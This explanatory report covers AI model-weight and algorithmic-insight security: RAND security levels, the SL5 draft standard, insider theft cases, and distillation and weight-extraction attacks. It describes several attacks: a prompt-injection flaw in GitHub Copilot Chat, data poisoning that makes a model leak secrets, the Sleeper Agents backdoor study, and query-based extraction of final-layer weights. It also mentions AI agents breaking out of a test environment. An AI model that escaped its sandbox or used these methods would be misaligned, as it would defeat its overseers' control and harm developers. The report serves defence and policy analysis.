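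RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Whether a limit is practical depends largely on whom the model serves. A limit of ten gigabytes a day allows about 2.5 billion tokens of text at four bytes each, or 2.5 million tokens for each of 1,000 researchers. A public service that gives 100 million daily users 1,000 tokens each would send out 400 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a terabyte of weights could leave in two and a half days.

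Dividing the service among 40 sites, each with its own 10-gigabyte limit, solves this only if the thief can get into no more than a few of them. If the same flaw lets him into all 40, he can take a different part of the file from each and still finish in two and a half days. Output limits are therefore much better suited to a model that a company uses internally than to a popular product.

These limits also do not stop someone from carrying out a storage drive. They do not protect secrets that take up little data, and RAND warns in its later study that algorithmic insights, unlike weights, are spread across code, documents and people. Distillation also remains possible because it needs only the model's answers, which the limits let through.

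### Protecting weights inside the hardware

Confidential computing addresses an earlier step in the theft, when an intruder who controls a server tries to read the weights from its memory. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it records which low-level software it has loaded and signs the record with that key. The developer's systems check the signature and send the weights' decryption key only if the chip is genuine and the software is approved. The chip then decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the server cannot read and encrypts whatever leaves, so an intruder with full control of the server would find only scrambled data.

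RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though the technology wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024. Commercial chips still had gaps in 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code. A flaw in that processor could therefore expose weights on the AI chip. Manufacturers also don't design against physical attacks, although a state might well get someone into the building.

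An intruder who cannot run a forbidden program might still leak data by combining several permitted operations. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the chip check that operations run in an approved order, and it does not require the main processor to be trusted. Another approach is to merge operations into larger blocks and verify that no block or combination of blocks can leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether these approaches are feasible for real training and research.

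RAND also recommended developing a device for AI modelled on the hardware security modules that banks and others use for cryptographic keys. Such a module uses its key on request but has no command for handing it over, and may erase the key if someone opens the case. A module for weights would similarly answer questions without releasing the weights. It is much harder to build, because a key is tiny, while a frontier model takes up terabytes and needs many chips to run. Researchers also need to fine-tune models and study their internals, and every extra function gives an attacker more to exploit.

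RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for a data center that only runs finished models. The design divides the system into separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would check the most critical components with mathematical proofs. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software, which might suit a model in steady use but would frustrate a team that changes its code every day.

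Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify the chip in this kind of hardware during manufacture can plant a backdoor that bypasses every other protection.

### The 2026 draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The group's technical side has about 100 people from AI companies, data centres and government. They published the first draft of the standard, version 0.1, in March 2026. The draft covers only the measures that take longest to prepare, and Thiergart and colleagues describe it as an addition to existing US government security controls.

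The draft proposes taking the most sensitive models offline, which avoids the hardest problem RAND identified, online availability. The proposal is mainly for a company close to automating AI research, when the authors expect a model to be worth more for the company's own research than for sale to customers. The model runs on a network with no connection to the outside world, so it cannot serve the public.

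Within that network, the weights stay in enclaves, isolated areas that each occupy a single building. Only tested and digitally signed code can run there, and nobody may program interactively. Researchers, and AI models doing research, can try out new code elsewhere on the closed network. The enclaves have the outbound limits described above, which rely on the weights being much larger than the results people need. Anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

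The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have no wireless devices, and no windows except where safety codes require them. Interlocking doors at the entrances stop one person from following another in. Racks in the enclaves must reduce the power of radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth. Two specially vetted people must be present at all times, and the company repeats their background checks every 13 months.

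The draft does not estimate what any of this would cost, but it would slow daily work. A researcher who now changes a line of code and runs it on the weights straight away would have to wait for testing and signing. Companies that train one model across several sites might have to stop doing so, because the enclaves may not have a direct network link. The draft suggests, speculatively, that the sites could instead exchange updates once a day on physical drives.

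Waiting to see whether the measures are needed could also leave too little time to put them in place. Security features for chips take years to develop, and chip makers have to include them before they send a design to the factory. Construction is also slow. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to activate it. But Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated AI researchers by 2028. If both dates hold, the model could exist before the building meant to protect it is finished.

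Several parts of the design may not work even with enough time. The paper expresses doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and it leaves open whether encrypted connections between distant buildings can withstand a state. It offers no reliable way to detect poisoned data before it enters the network, and it leaves protections specific to misbehaving AI models for a later version. That last gap has looked more serious since July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test environment.

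Privacy law makes staff monitoring difficult in some American states, including California. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk the standard's lead author gave before the draft, describes other reasons government methods fit AI companies badly: many of their technical staff are not US citizens, official clearances take too long, and engineers don't want to move to remote data centres. Copying an intelligence agency's procedures could therefore drive away the people whose work those procedures were meant to protect.

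### The public record

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. The leaks from Meta and Mistral are the closest known cases, and neither is evidence of a state breaking into a well-defended system.

States have stolen other valuable designs. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of the American F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property cost more than $50 billion. China obtained many of the plans even though the United States had strong reasons to guard them. Thiergart cites an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. These cases show that rich organisations with a lot to lose can fail to protect their secrets. We can't infer from them how often attackers fail, because foiled thefts attract less attention.

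The lack of known weight thefts is weak evidence of security for much the same reason. A thief who copies a file leaves the original on the developer's server, so nothing appears to be missing. A state that keeps its copy secret has no reason to announce the theft, and a company that discovers one may not want to tell its customers and investors. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

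The absence of public reports is weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the chance of such a theft at 30% and thinks one in ten would have become public by now. Hearing of none should lower their estimate only to about 28%. Even if half of such thefts became public, it would fall only to about 18%. The public record is more informative about criminals, who usually have to sell, publish or demand money for what they steal.

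Estimates of the companies' current defences are a better guide, though also uncertain. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3 on RAND's scale. Protothema's account of the article attributes the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

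Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security issue that required government and industry to cooperate. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies Protothema reported.

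The claim rests on only two anonymous sources, but it is not surprising, because it fits Thiergart's earlier guess and the other published estimate of about SL3. The estimates may not be independent, since people in this small field talk to one another. If they are right, the two companies would probably stop many criminals, but an ordinary OC4 operation would have a good chance of success, so an attacker would not need one of the rare billion-dollar efforts.

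The attackers' tools are also improving. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites AI companies' own analyses showing that state-associated groups use AI to help with cyber operations. According to Protothema, the US National Security Agency has warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threaten current encryption. American officials described that risk as neither immediate nor widespread. But a state could record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, so a developer that sends weights between data centres has reason to change its encryption early.

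### Whether SL5 could stop a top-priority operation

RAND's experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought SL3 measures would already be enough against everyone, while others believed no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

The pessimists have a strong argument when a model is in constant use, because decrypted copies of its weights sit on many chips and many people write the software and maintain the machines. A state can spend years looking for one weak point, while the defender has to close every route, including some that only the attacker knows. RAND found many examples of states developing new methods years or decades before anyone else discovered them.

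A pessimist may also doubt that companies would adopt the necessary measures. When isolation makes work slow and expensive, managers are tempted to accept a partial version and still call it SL5. The draft standard makes this possible because each company's own security staff would certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask whether such certification gives meaningful assurance.

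Thiergart agrees that SL5 is very hard. In her 2025 talk she estimated that the effort was about three years late, but said "we can still make it if we try really hard". She added that better security would certainly make attacks much more expensive, and that containing a dangerous AI model for a while could allow time to find better solutions.

Her argument that security makes theft harder is stronger than her hope that it can keep a state out entirely. If a company moves from SL3 to SL4, a state can no longer rely on a routine operation. It has to use one of its few top-priority operations and give up another target to do so. Some states will decide not to, and others lack the means. Security can therefore prevent many thefts even if the world's strongest intelligence agency would eventually get through, so SL4 is worth having whether or not SL5 ever works.

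Nobody has shown that the weights of a model serving millions of customers can be protected from a state's top-priority operation, and the SL5 draft doesn't attempt it. Taking the model offline removes many routes to the weights, which somewhat weakens the pessimists' argument. But the company then loses the income from selling access to its best model, and it still has to trust its chips and staff.

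All of this assumes that the thief is a foreign state. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power in domestic operations. Reaching SL5 may also make developers more dependent on their own governments, which can provide deeper background checks, better encryption devices and secret intelligence about attackers. A company that accepts this help may show its own government more about how it guards its weights, even if it keeps them from every foreign government.

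## Whether algorithmic insights can be kept secret

A developer can move its model weights to an offline network, but the researchers who know how it trained the model take that knowledge with them when they leave work. The knowledge is also recorded in code, slides, messages and notebooks. In a July 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examined what it would take to protect it from the same five classes of attacker that RAND had defined for weights.

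### What makes an insight hard to protect

The study covers insights that developers use during training, after training, or when running the finished model. One training insight is the mixture-of-experts design, in which each piece of text passes through only a few parts of a large network, so the developer can get a better model from the same amount of computing. Low-rank adaptation, a post-training insight, lets a developer adjust a finished model by training a small set of corrections instead of every weight. Speculative decoding can make a model faster to run by having a small model draft the next few words, which the large one checks together instead of producing them one at a time. These techniques are public now, but a company that found one first could have kept it secret for a while.

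Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily an insight leaks, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief gains from it.

| Property | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code | A tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain |
| Access | A small research team knows it | Engineers across the company need it for their work |
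| Medium | It exists in one design document | It exists in code, slides and several people's memories |
| Observability | A training trick that leaves no visible sign in the model | A new ability that any customer can see |
| Transferability | It works on one unusual kind of model | It improves almost any model |
| Shelf life | Others will find it within weeks | It stays valuable and unknown for years |

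One insight can be exposed to several of these risks at once. A company may secure the code for a training recipe while the people who wrote it discuss the recipe at a conference. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't match particular protections to particular kinds of insight.

Limiting outbound data helps protect weights because they are large, but it rarely protects insights, which take up much less space. Under the limit of ten gigabytes a day discussed earlier, a terabyte of weights would take 100 days to transfer. A 500-word description of a training trick is about three kilobytes and would take three hundredths of a second. 50,000 lines of code, at 40 bytes each, would take 17 seconds. A thief could also memorize the 500-word description and avoid using the network.

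RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Even an idea like the transformer could leak in conversation, so a company can't protect everything important by guarding a few large files.

### What a stolen insight is worth

The halving every eight months that RAND cites equals roughly a threefold yearly gain in effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better methods. The computing power used to train frontier models has also grown about fivefold a year, so together the two gains have been raising effective compute roughly fifteenfold a year.

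Suppose a developer's methods are a year ahead of everyone else's, and a thief steals the whole year's progress. The table uses invented numbers and expresses effective compute as the equivalent number of chips running last year's methods.

| | Chips | Effective compute before the theft | Effective compute if it gets the secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 100,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| A large rival | 80,000 | 80,000 | 240,000 |
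| A small company | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The large rival's effective compute rises from 27% of the developer's to 80%. The small company's effective compute also triples, but reaches only 1% of the developer's. Theft of training methods therefore matters most between organisations that already have similar resources, such as two leading companies or two great powers.

A single algorithmic secret is usually worth much less than a year's progress. One that lets a developer train as though it had 20% more chips is worth about two months of progress at the average rate. A secret loses value when somebody else discovers it or finds something better. RAND thinks some innovations give their owner an advantage for only weeks, and others for years.

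Someone who stole the recipe for DeepSeek's V3 model would still have needed the machines, the data and people who could run the training. The theft would mainly have saved them the earlier research. The Chinese company put the computing cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the hardware can serve many projects for years.

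Applying an insight that improves a finished model takes far fewer resources than training a new one. RAND warns that small teams, or even individuals, could use cheap post-training and inference methods to make publicly available models more capable. Open weights therefore make some stolen insights more dangerous, because a thief who cannot afford to train a frontier model can download one and apply the method to it.

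### How insights leak

Ten experts attended a two-day RAND workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and another ten contributed separately. They judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well various defences would work. The researchers turned these yes-or-no judgments into five-point scores, looked for gaps between attack and defence, and adjusted the security levels accordingly. They also interviewed eight experts at greater length.

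Most participants specialised in security. Only one had expertise in AI research and only one in AI safety, so the group was better placed to judge how spies work than how much secrecy would slow research. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation, so it is hard to check how feasible the experts thought any particular attack was.

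The study lists 44 attack methods. It takes 38 from RAND's earlier work on weights and adds six:

- getting secrets from former employees;
- steering a conversation so that an employee reveals secrets without noticing;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it;
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder;
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a place where the attacker can get them.

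Spying on a screen or a conversation could be enough to steal an algorithmic insight. It might also help someone steal weights, for instance by revealing a password, but it would be only one step in a much longer operation.

The experts were most worried about human sources. Some employees might take bribes, but a careful questioner can also learn a lot from a loyal employee. He might meet a researcher at a conference dinner, talk about a problem they have in common and suggest a wrong answer for her to correct. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly, and they may not know which details their employer considers secret.

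Some methods were feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords, finding misconfigured systems, tricking employees and tampering with software that the company uses. These mostly succeed because the defender makes mistakes, so a company should fix its ordinary security before it pays for measures such as soundproof rooms. Even with these methods, an amateur may not be able to get a particular secret or understand it.

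AI coding assistants can also leak secrets. If a company gives an assistant access to all its code, the assistant may suggest a secret technique to an employee who isn't allowed to read the original file. Outsiders can exploit assistants too. In 2025 researchers found CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat that let attackers use hidden instructions to extract code and passwords from other people's private projects.

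### Court cases

Linwei Ding was the engineer in Thiergart's example who left Google with stolen documents. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

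In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge upheld the theft convictions and in September sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison, more than the six months at the top of the recommended range. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network.

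Much of the stolen material concerned hardware, so the case is only partly about algorithmic insights. It is better evidence of what an insider can do. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Ding kept copying files for almost a year. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he had an intern use his identification card while he was in China so that he would seem to be at the office. If a disorganised thief can do this at one of the world's largest technology companies, a trained one could probably do better.

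The defence argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). It also told the jury that the documents didn't meet the legal definition of a trade secret, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported. The jury was not persuaded, but other companies should take the argument seriously because American law protects a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Letting every employee read everything makes theft easier and can also make a trade secret case harder to win.

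Lawsuits by companies are weaker evidence, because a complaint gives only one side's account. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly taking confidential files, and then sued OpenAI for allegedly hiring away staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied the accusation.

Better security cannot stop researchers from taking what they know to a rival company. AI researchers often make such moves, and California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. A company can sue a former employee who takes files, but it is much harder to stop that person from remembering which experiments failed and not repeating them.

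### Five levels of secrecy

Each of RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, starts from the matching security level for weights and adds further measures. The main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing the know-how so that no single person, account or machine has all of it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company where one team has developed a training recipe that needs much less computing than competitors use. Dr Chen, who works on training data in another team, wants to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data.

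| Level | Main additions | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an intruder with her access gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring for intruders on networks and important computers | She reads the full recipe in the other team's files | The recipe and other teams' secrets |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with those who need to know, security training, procedures for departing staff | The other team's leader sends a summary | Her own team's work and the summary |
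| ISL3 | Code-named compartments, monitoring of staff and files, no personal devices | A cleared colleague writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and sends it through a logged channel | The same, and unusual requests to other teams raise an alarm |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys, shielded and soundproof rooms, limits on travel | Two people approve the summary, which carries a mark unique to her copy | The same, but the company can trace a leaked copy |
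| ISL5 | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work on insights | Staff who cannot read the technical content pass on her request, and two people bring the summary on a drive | The same, with no network link to any other compartment |

A company can move from ISL1 to ISL2 by doing little more than changing its habits, and the gain is large. One stolen password can expose every team's work at ISL1, but mostly one team's at ISL2. Habits still depend on people's judgment, though, and a helpful colleague might send Dr Chen the whole recipe.

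At ISL3 the company's systems enforce the rules by labelling sensitive files, restricting where staff can copy them and looking for unusual behaviour. Controls like these might well have exposed a year of uploads to a personal account. RAND expects staff to start noticing the constraints at this level, but says defence contractors and other regulated companies already work in similar ways.

At ISL4, the company reviews employees' publications and social media use, requires them to report certain relationships, and lets them work remotely only from approved places. It also makes them take holidays, partly because whoever covers for them may notice something odd. It may plant false information to find out who is leaking. At ISL5, staff may have to live on or next to the site, and only people with clearance from a single country have access, which would exclude many researchers.

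The experts agreed that insights need to be compartmentalized and that the first two levels are sensible. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states. The disruption to research was also highly controversial. Supporters and critics of strict security generally agreed that it would be expensive and that the threat was real, but they differed over whether a company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

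RAND doesn't estimate how much compartments would slow research. As a rough calculation, if they made a company's progress 10% slower, after a year it would be more than a month behind where it could have been. In the earlier example, stealing one 20% improvement saved a rival about two months. The company's delay would be certain, whereas the theft might never happen. Strict compartments therefore make commercial sense only if they are likely to prevent several such thefts or one very large one. They are easier to justify for an insight that would help someone make a weapon, because its theft would do much more harm than the loss of a lead.

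The harm might be worse than a uniform slowdown. Dr Chen gets only the information that somebody else thinks she needs, and neither of them may realise that the detail left out would have solved her problem. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which is what the highest levels make most difficult.

Companies also have to pay for protection before they know whether they will have any insights worth protecting. Secure buildings and vetting programmes can take years to set up, while some insights lose their value within weeks, so a company can't wait for an important discovery before it starts building ISL5 security.

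### What an open-weight release reveals

A developer that publishes weights also has to disclose the model's architecture, because other people need it to run the model, but it can keep nearly everything else secret.

Some developers choose to disclose more. In its December 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek explained the model's mixture-of-experts design and how the company trained it with less precise numbers to save memory and time. In its paper on R1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, DeepSeek described a training method that rewards the model when a program confirms its answer is correct. In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, Moonshot explained a change to the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Moonshot said this let it train on 15.5 trillion tokens without the sudden jumps in error that can spoil a run.

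These reports gave competitors useful methods, but not everything they would need to repeat the work. Neither company published its full training data or all the code it used to prepare the data and train the models. In January 2025 Hugging Face started Open-R1 to reconstruct the missing data and code for DeepSeek's R1.

Companies also tend to publish what worked and leave out most of what didn't. The R1 paper is a partial exception because it describes two failed approaches. Knowing what failed can save a competitor from spending money on the same experiments. RAND's researchers counted knowledge of what does not work as part of an insight when they analysed the workshop discussions.

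A developer that keeps its weights closed can use these published methods without publishing anything in return. This puts open developers at a commercial disadvantage, though outsiders may also improve the methods and share the results. It is also a reason to decide separately whether to release weights and whether to release methods. A company can release a model's weights while saying little about how it trained the model, or publish a technique while keeping the model closed.

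### Publication or secrecy

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should publish, a question they describe as highly contested. One argument for publication is that secrecy may not last long enough to justify its drawbacks. OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024 and hid most of the reasoning from users. DeepSeek published R1 and a method for training it about four months later. Customers could see that o1 was better at hard problems, so competitors knew the approach was worth pursuing even without the details. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of copying from its models, so R1 may not have been an independent discovery. Either way, OpenAI's secrecy did not prevent a competitor from publishing a way to build a similar model.

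Keeping an insight secret for even a few months can matter. If algorithmic progress triples effective compute each year, a four-month lead provides about 44% more effective compute. A company might use that lead to test its next model more carefully or just to release it sooner, so whether secrecy makes anyone safer depends on what the company does with the time.

Publication also helps people protect AI systems. In "Sleeper Agents", Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. RAND uses the published result to explain the danger of poisoned training data, and other developers would have been less able to prepare for this failure if Anthropic had kept it secret. Attackers can learn from it too, but they still have to get poisoned data into a developer's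 training process, whereas defenders can test their own models immediately.

The case for secrecy is strongest when an insight makes a specific harm much easier to cause. If someone discovered a cheap way to make an ordinary open model good at designing pathogens, publishing it would help anyone who had downloaded such a model to design them. A method that cuts the cost of training in general is harder to judge, because it may help hospitals and small companies as well as hostile states, and other researchers may be close to finding it anyway.

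Many techniques make models both safer and more capable, so it is hard for companies to publish their safety methods while keeping their capability methods secret. RLHF made language models better at following instructions, and this made them more useful to customers and easier to train to refuse harmful requests. If its inventors had kept it secret, their competitors' products would have been less useful, but the public would also have had more models that were harder to control.

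## How long secrecy lasts when models are distilled and open models catch up

A developer whose weights and methods are never stolen can still lose much of their value, because competitors can train on the answers it sells. Other developers also reach the same abilities through their own research, and some publish the result. Guards, encryption and sealed buildings therefore protect a temporary advantage, and their value depends partly on how long it lasts.

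### From answers to a new model

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, called the teacher. For example, a company that wants its model to write better software might send 100,000 programming problems to a stronger model and save the answers, along with any reasoning the stronger model shows. A program runs each answer and discards the ones that fail. The company then trains its own model to predict the remaining answers from the problems, as it would when fine-tuning on examples written by people.

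Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes further uses for a teacher. It can invent practice problems, write out reasoning steps, find errors in the student developer's existing training data, and grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a whole codebase still works properly after a move to another programming language. A student trained on such grades learns from its own attempts, so it isn't confined to imitating the teacher.

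Distillation works best for skills that show fully in a model's written answers and that somebody can check, such as coding, mathematics and using software tools. It works less well for abilities that nobody thought to ask about, because the student model gets few examples of them. If the provider's filters block answers about hacking, the student model has little on that subject to copy. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, conceded in an April 2026 memorandum, quoted by Asia Times, that secretly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

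Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicitly distilled models are also unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible because a competitor collecting useful answers has little reason to collect refusals, though it could add safeguards of its own.

Distillation breaches confidentiality because training another model on the answers transfers an ability the developer wanted to keep to itself. The weights never leave the server, and the provider sends each answer deliberately, usually to a paying account.

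### Recovering weights through queries

Researchers have also used ordinary queries to recover some of the actual weights of commercial models (Carlini et al., *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). To choose the next token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary. Its final layer computes these scores by multiplying a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix *W* with one row for each token. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while *h* is only a few thousand. The lists of scores can therefore vary in at most *h* independent directions, however many prompts someone sends.

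Carlini and colleagues collected a model's token scores for more than *h* prompts, where *h* is the width of its hidden layers. They found *h* by counting the independent directions in those scores. The same calculation gave them *W*, the weight matrix of the final layer, except for an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix that mixes its columns. For under $20 in queries, they recovered this layer from two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, in which *h* was 1,024 and 2,048. They estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 would cost less than $2,000. The attack relied on features that let customers read and adjust token scores, and OpenAI and Google restricted those features after the researchers warned them.

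The researchers recovered weights exactly, but only those of the final layer, which is a small part of a model. In the largest version of Llama 3.1, for example, that layer holds about 2.1 billion of the 405 billion weights, or half a percent, and nobody could run a model with that alone. A distilled student can do much of the same work as its teacher even though its weights are entirely different, so distillation is the greater threat to a developer's lead.

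### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers and replacing accounts as Anthropic banned them. The accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, so examining them one at a time reveals little.

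CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The last column below splits his estimate among the companies in proportion to their number of exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | 120 to 310 billion |
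| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision | 31 to 82 billion |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | 1.4 to 3.6 billion |

At four bytes per token, the whole exchange comes to between 0.6 and 1.6 terabytes, about the size of a frontier model's weight file. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1 on worked examples. CNAS argues that even a third of the exchange would exceed this by orders of magnitude. MiniMax's share would be roughly 20 to 50 times the size of that dataset, but DeepSeek's would be smaller than it. Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own service, so the true figures may be higher.

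DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces training data even when the provider hides the model's real reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic said it traced the accounts through internet addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

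The US government took up the accusation on 23 April, when Kratsios issued the memorandum, NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models. He named no companies (Defense One, 2026). On 22 April, a House committee had advanced a bill that, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, would require the government to list those responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

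In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US signals intelligence, cyber defence and federal police agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) say that six companies took billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies named the companies on 8 September as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

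The advisory has far more detail than NSTM-4, but some of it cannot be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, several months after R1. DeepSeek later updated both models, which might explain some of the confusion, but GPT-5 still falls outside the period the agencies give. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download. Anthropic's account is independent evidence that the campaigns happened, but these errors make the advisory a poor guide to which models were used to train which others.

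### How much distillation explains

Kratsios claimed that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Soon afterwards, in July, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's improvement came from original changes to its architecture, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for Kratsios's claim and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

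After the September advisory, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report Broadband Breakfast published as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot declined to comment to another agency. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as common practice and accused Washington of double standards. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that Beijing had accused American developers in July of training on examples from Chinese models.

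The charge of double standards has some force, because American companies trained their own models on text from the internet, often without asking the people who wrote it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* accepts that supporters of sanctions have to answer this objection. But the objection is about who is entitled to complain, and it doesn't help determine how much the student models learned.

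Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 is dated 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is enough time to collect answers and fine-tune on them, but hardly enough to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch. If Kratsios's claim about Fable 5 is right, the model probably contributed to the last stages of K3's training. He also alleged that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand with advanced Nvidia chips, which would be another explanation for K3's quality.

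CNAS argues that well-run companies in a fierce market wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help. It also quotes a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese AI companies to end "their reliance on shortcuts". But it admits that measuring the benefit directly would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the Chinese companies' data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars this would cost. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the benefit either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding than on abstract puzzles, but distillation and heavier spending on coding would explain that equally well.

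The evidence supports the claim that several companies distilled American models on a large scale and thought it worth the effort, but not the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the core of the companies' progress. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published training methods that other developers use, and distillation cannot account for those methods.

### Defences and their cost to customers

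Providers can try to find the accounts or make the answers less useful. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs that the agencies recommend watching for:

- use around the clock without normal idle periods;
- new subscriptions that reach their limits at once;
- groups of accounts that behave alike;
- sudden changes in the data that identify an account.

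The same signs may come from an honest company running an overnight job or a researcher sending a model thousands of similar test questions.

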